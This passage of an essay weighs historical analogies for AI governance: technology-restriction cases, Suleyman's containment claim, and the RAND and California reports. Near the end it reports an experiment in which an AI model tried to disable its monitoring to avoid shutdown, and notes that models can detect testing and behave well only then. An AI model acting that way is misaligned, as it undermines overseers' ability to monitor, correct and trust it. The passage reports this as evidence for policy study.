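6. Find the best case for the opposite conclusion. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people studies of capital punishment to evaluate. Telling them to be unbiased did not stop them from favouring the studies they agreed with. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction did.
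7. Assign a weight, as a range, by combining doubts about the history with doubts about the transfer, much as Ord and colleagues do for scientific risk assessments.
8. Say what observation would change the answer. Neustadt and May call this "Alexander's question". Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked the government's vaccine advisers in March 1976 what evidence would persuade them to stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting everyone. They never settled on an answer.

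### Why leaders keep bad analogies

Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) gives reason to doubt that any such list will change a leader's mind. Khong used documents and interviews to study why Lyndon Johnson's government began bombing North Vietnam in early 1965 and committed large numbers of ground troops that July. Officials compared Vietnam with several earlier cases, above all the Korean War. In Korea the United States had saved a southern ally from a communist north, but China had entered the war when American troops approached its border. Khong argues that this comparison explains why Johnson intervened and why he rejected the heavier bombing his military chiefs wanted, which might have drawn China into this war too.

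George Ball, the under secretary of state, attacked the comparison between Vietnam and Korea in a long memo in October 1964. South Korea had a stable government, an army willing to fight and a United Nations mandate, and the North had openly invaded. South Vietnam had one coup after another, an exhausted population and what many countries regarded as an internal rebellion. Ball's colleagues read his objections and went on using the analogy.

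Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memo comparing France's position in 1954 with America's in 1965. He found many differences and concluded that the comparison failed. The people around Johnson could list similarities and differences, but they examined the analogy they disliked much more closely than the one they liked.

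Khong explains this with research on how people process information. People who understand a situation through a familiar case tend to overlook or explain away whatever doesn't fit. A more cynical explanation is that officials had already decided and used Korea to sell the decision. Khong replies that they also used the analogy in private, and that it fits the particular options they chose. His reply is fairly persuasive, though officials could have worried about China simply because it borders Vietnam, without thinking of Korea.

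We therefore don't know whether a checklist can help. Experiments with structured analogies and forecasting training found modest gains in accuracy, but no careers or wars depended on the participants' answers. I know of no test of Neustadt and May's lists on leaders making real decisions.

Bundy's memo suggests how to make the lists harder to abuse. Someone who doubts the analogy should fill them in and ask the same questions of rival analogies. Before the argument begins, the decision-maker should write down how much weight the analogy deserves and an answer to Alexander's question. A determined president could ignore this, as Johnson's advisers ignored Ball. The procedure is more likely to help the staff who draft the options, since they have less invested in the outcome.

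### Testing the claim that technologies almost always spread

Suleyman's argument about containment is a fair test of the procedure, because Suleyman and Bhaskar say they would like nothing more than for someone to prove it wrong. He argues that technologies almost always spread, that nuclear weapons are at best a partial exception, and that AI will therefore spread too. This is a claim about frequency, which is the use of history that needs the most evidence. Suleyman refers to "such technologies as nuclear weaponry", which leaves room for other exceptions, but he names none. Asterisk is more definite, saying that jet engines, microwave ovens, radar, computers and virtually every other invention of the 1940s spread around the world, but the bomb did not.

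The conclusion can't be tested until someone defines "contained", and Suleyman's definition is too broad to test because it covers everything from monitoring a technology to closing it down. In his essay, he says the aim is to keep a technology safe, not to stop it, and he counts the bomb as uncontained partly because nuclear material vanished from a US government employee's car in 2017. By that standard, a single theft would count as a failure of containment, even if only nine countries have the weapon.

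Two narrower questions are more useful. Did the technology stay rare, or within an agreed cap, for ten years after people began restricting it? Did the restriction work without a serious breach?

Checking the history removes one popular counterexample. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by lupusyonderboy, treats Tokugawa Japan's abandonment of firearms as a natural experiment because the country cut itself off from the world for 214 years. The historian David Howell showed in 2009 that Japanese farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from animals, so Japan never abandoned firearms in the way the argument requires.

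For the reference class, a reasonable rule is to include modern technologies that governments or scientists tried to restrict across borders because they feared the harm. Anyone compiling such a list already knows how most of the cases ended, so the rule needs to admit failures as readily as successes. These ten cases fit it:

| Attempt at restriction | Rare or capped for ten years? | No serious breach? |
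|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air (Hague declaration, 1899) | No | No |
| Battleships (Washington Naval Treaty, 1922) | Yes | No |
| Nuclear weapons (NPT, 1968) | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons (convention of 1972) | Partly | No |
| Gene-splicing experiments (scientists' moratorium, 1974) | No | Yes |
| Strong encryption (US export controls, from the 1970s) | Partly | No |
| CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer (Montreal Protocol, 1987) | Yes | No |
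| Human reproductive cloning (national bans, from the late 1990s) | Yes | Yes |
| Birth of gene-edited babies (calls for a moratorium, 2015) | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons (UN talks, from about 2013) | No | No |

The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme, but few other states built such weapons. The moratorium on gene-splicing fails the first test because it succeeded. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that laboratories everywhere observed it until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules, after which the research spread. A Chinese scientist broke the restraint on gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for three years. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reports that after eight years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments had found virtually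 no common ground and barely agreed to hold ten more days of talks.

CFCs are an awkward example for Suleyman's argument. He uses them to show that inventors can't foresee the damage their inventions will do, but governments also closed CFCs down after they had spread worldwide, which is the hardest part of his own definition of containment.

Five of the ten cases pass the ten-year test and two partly pass it. Only two pass the strict test. Suleyman's class, the 24 general-purpose technologies that Air University describes, has no cases of restraint. If each past case counts as a fifth of a case, to allow for the differences from AI, the estimated chance that a restriction on AI would hold is about 15 percent from Suleyman's class, 35 percent from the ten cases under the strict test and 55 percent under the ten-year test. These figures partly measure different things, since a technology can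 stay rare for ten years and still be everywhere after fifty, and the difference matters a great deal to a government that mainly wants time to prepare.

The history is more discouraging for a third class of technologies, those that anyone can copy as information. Encryption is the clearest example. Vermeer thinks American export controls probably slowed its spread, but the users who most worried the security agencies obtained it anyway, and the government largely dismantled the controls around 2000.

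### Where the argument ends up

In Suleyman's account, technologies spread because demand lowers costs and lower costs bring in more users. The five clear successes in restricting a technology mostly lacked some part of this mechanism. Few people wanted to clone themselves or edit their children's genes. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs. Battleships needed shipyards, nuclear bombs needed uranium, and both needed a great deal of money. None of the five restricted something that billions of people wanted, that anyone could copy and that had no substitute.

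Listing what is known, unclear and presumed shows how far this applies to AI. We know that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that users can strip out its safeguards cheaply. It is unclear whether leading models will keep needing huge numbers of scarce chips, and AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has doubts. Suleyman presumes that demand for AI in general will bring its dangerous abilities with it. That may be wrong, because a company that wants help with its accounts has no use for a model that can design a virus.

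The best opposing case also comes from nuclear history. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison count the avoidance of nuclear war and the slow spread of the bomb among America's most significant achievements. They agree with Suleyman on nearly all the facts, but they compare the outcome with what people expected in 1945, while he compares it with complete safety. They also credit American leadership, which is only one of several explanations for nuclear restraint. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* rejects as too simple another popular explanation, that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop proliferation.

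Suleyman looks right that useful AI will spread, and the chance of keeping an openly released model out of circulation is close to zero. But "inevitable" is too strong a word for the spread of the most dangerous abilities, or of the capacity to train the most powerful models. A 20 to 50 percent chance of keeping those within a small, monitored group for ten years seems defensible. That range is wide, but it supports a different policy than inevitability would, because a one-in-three chance of ten more years to prepare justifies a lot of diplomatic effort.

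The estimate should fall sharply if someone trains a model with such abilities on ordinary computers, which would remove the physical bottleneck. It should rise if the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and the agreement survives its first serious dispute.

### RAND and California

Two recent reports show how people who advise governments use history. One, by Vermeer for RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them, but also because they differ from one another.

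For each case, he lists similarities to AI and differences from it, much as Neustadt and May advise. He concludes that something like nuclear governance may suit AI if it proves very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. If it poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he looks to genetic engineering and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

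The best thing about the report is that it states its conclusions conditionally, so readers know which facts about AI to watch. It also compares failures with successes. Restraint on gene-splicing held while researchers agreed about the risks, and the encryption controls broke down after companies and the government stopped agreeing. This is some evidence for the report's view that shared norms matter, although growing commercial demand could have ended both the agreement and the controls.

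The main weakness in Vermeer's method is that he chooses cases because they are already famous. This makes sense for testing popular proposals, but four famous cases can't show how often any approach works, and he gives no probabilities. His criteria are also loose. He admits in a footnote that the features pointing to nuclear-style governance could equally describe self-driving cars, which hardly anyone wants an international body to inspect. He also repeats the common mistake of presenting Kennedy's warning about nuclear proliferation as a prediction, which he would have caught by checking specialist work.

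California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the second report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from the internet's early design and from the tobacco and energy industries. They looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and relied partly on documents from the time. Their treatment of counterfactuals is more careful than that in most writing on AI.

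Vermeer thinks the internet's early development may be a best case for leaving a technology largely in private hands, while Bommasani and colleagues see a missed chance to build in security. Their example is a program that a student released in 1988, which disabled or infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Both views can be right, since Vermeer is judging innovation and Bommasani and colleagues are judging safety. But Vermeer declines to say whether more government control would have been better, because when a technology is young and still easy to change, people don't yet know what harm it will do. Bommasani and colleagues needed to answer that point. They also estimate the damage inconsistently, putting the cost to the United States at millions of dollars a year but consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

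The tobacco and energy cases support a recommendation to "trust but verify" what AI companies say about their products. Tobacco firms knew from their own research that smoking was harmful, yet paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harm. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately while the company called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives. Some commenters on the draft still objected that AI companies are more open than tobacco and oil companies were.

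These cases prove that companies can hide what they know about serious dangers, which is enough to justify independent checks if the checks are cheap. They can't show how often companies do this, because both industries are notorious for having done it. Estimating how often it happens would also require looking at industries that called their products safe and were right.

The energy case also fits the recommendation less well than it seems. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have led to better policy, but they also report that academic scientists were publishing projections that matched Exxon's. Governments already had independent evidence and did little with it. The obstacle may have been the cost of giving up oil, which outside assessment would not have reduced.

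The report's shorter case studies of successes, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, partly balance the selection of cases. Bommasani and colleagues also list differences that weaken their comparisons, which few advocates of a historical comparison do. They point out that a state can enforce a building code within its borders but can't do the same for software, and that drivers can reduce their own risk by buckling up, while nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society.

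RAND has also tried using history for the more modest purpose of generating ideas. At a workshop in June 2024, participants imagined a good future with AI and worked backwards to how society might have reached it, drawing on past transformations (RAND, 2025). For this purpose, the historical examples needed to be suggestive more than representative.

### Too slow, too disputed, too new

Not every analogy needs all eight steps, which helps officials who may have little time. An analogy that only raises a question can stop at the first step, and if AI plainly lacks the mechanism, there is no need to settle what happened in the historical case. Neustadt and May wrote for busy officials, and their lists fit on a sheet of paper. A decision that must be made within an hour is a poor occasion for a new historical argument, but governments could ask historians to review the most popular cases in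 advance, since the same dozen or so keep coming up.

Historians agree about how many countries have nuclear weapons, and they now agree that the stirrup did not create feudalism. Where they disagree, an adviser can work out which policy each account supports. If every serious explanation of nuclear restraint supports keeping track of advanced chips, a government can start doing so without settling the dispute. If the explanations support different policies, the government learns before spending money that its choice depends on an unsettled question.

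A better objection is that AI is too new for historical comparisons. No earlier technology could write software, hold a conversation and help to design its successor, so there may be no useful precedent for a society of such machines. But much of AI policy concerns people in familiar positions, such as companies that know more than their regulators, rival states that distrust each other's promises, and managers deciding whether to buy new equipment. Precedents for their behaviour still apply when the technology is new. The objection also applies to reassuring comparisons. Someone who says AI is too new to compare with nuclear weapons can't consistently cite society's survival of the motor car as a reason not to worry.

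### When to measure instead

Measurement should replace analogy when a question is about an AI system itself and a test can answer it before the decision is made. For example, researchers can give one group of novices a chatbot and another group a search engine, then compare what each can do. This is more useful than debating whether a chatbot resembles a library or a weapons expert. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison to assess what they call marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do.

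Experiments already provide better evidence than some analogies. Bommasani and colleagues describe one in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable monitoring in 5 percent of trials after it came to believe that people were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal. This result is more informative about whether AI systems might resist control than any comparison with chimpanzees or conquistadors, although the researchers had set up the situation to provoke such behaviour.

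These tests have limits, so no one should trust them completely. Bommasani and colleagues call current methods "nascent and ad hoc" and cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only under testing would produce a reassuring but worthless result. If testers can't rule that out, the results deserve less weight, as a doubtful analogy does.

Evidence from a model also comes too late for some decisions. A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training it, but can test its abilities only after building it and see its effect on society only after releasing it. A government deciding today whether to allow a much larger model has no such model to test. It can extend the trend from existing models, which is usually better evidence than the history of another technology, but trends in test scores don't show how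 people will respond.

Experiments and history often inform different parts of the same decision. Engineers can test whether inspectors can detect a hidden training run by hiding one and having the inspectors look for it. No laboratory experiment can show how the US or Chinese government would respond to catching the other cheating, so the best evidence available on that question is still the record of arms control, even though it is disputed.
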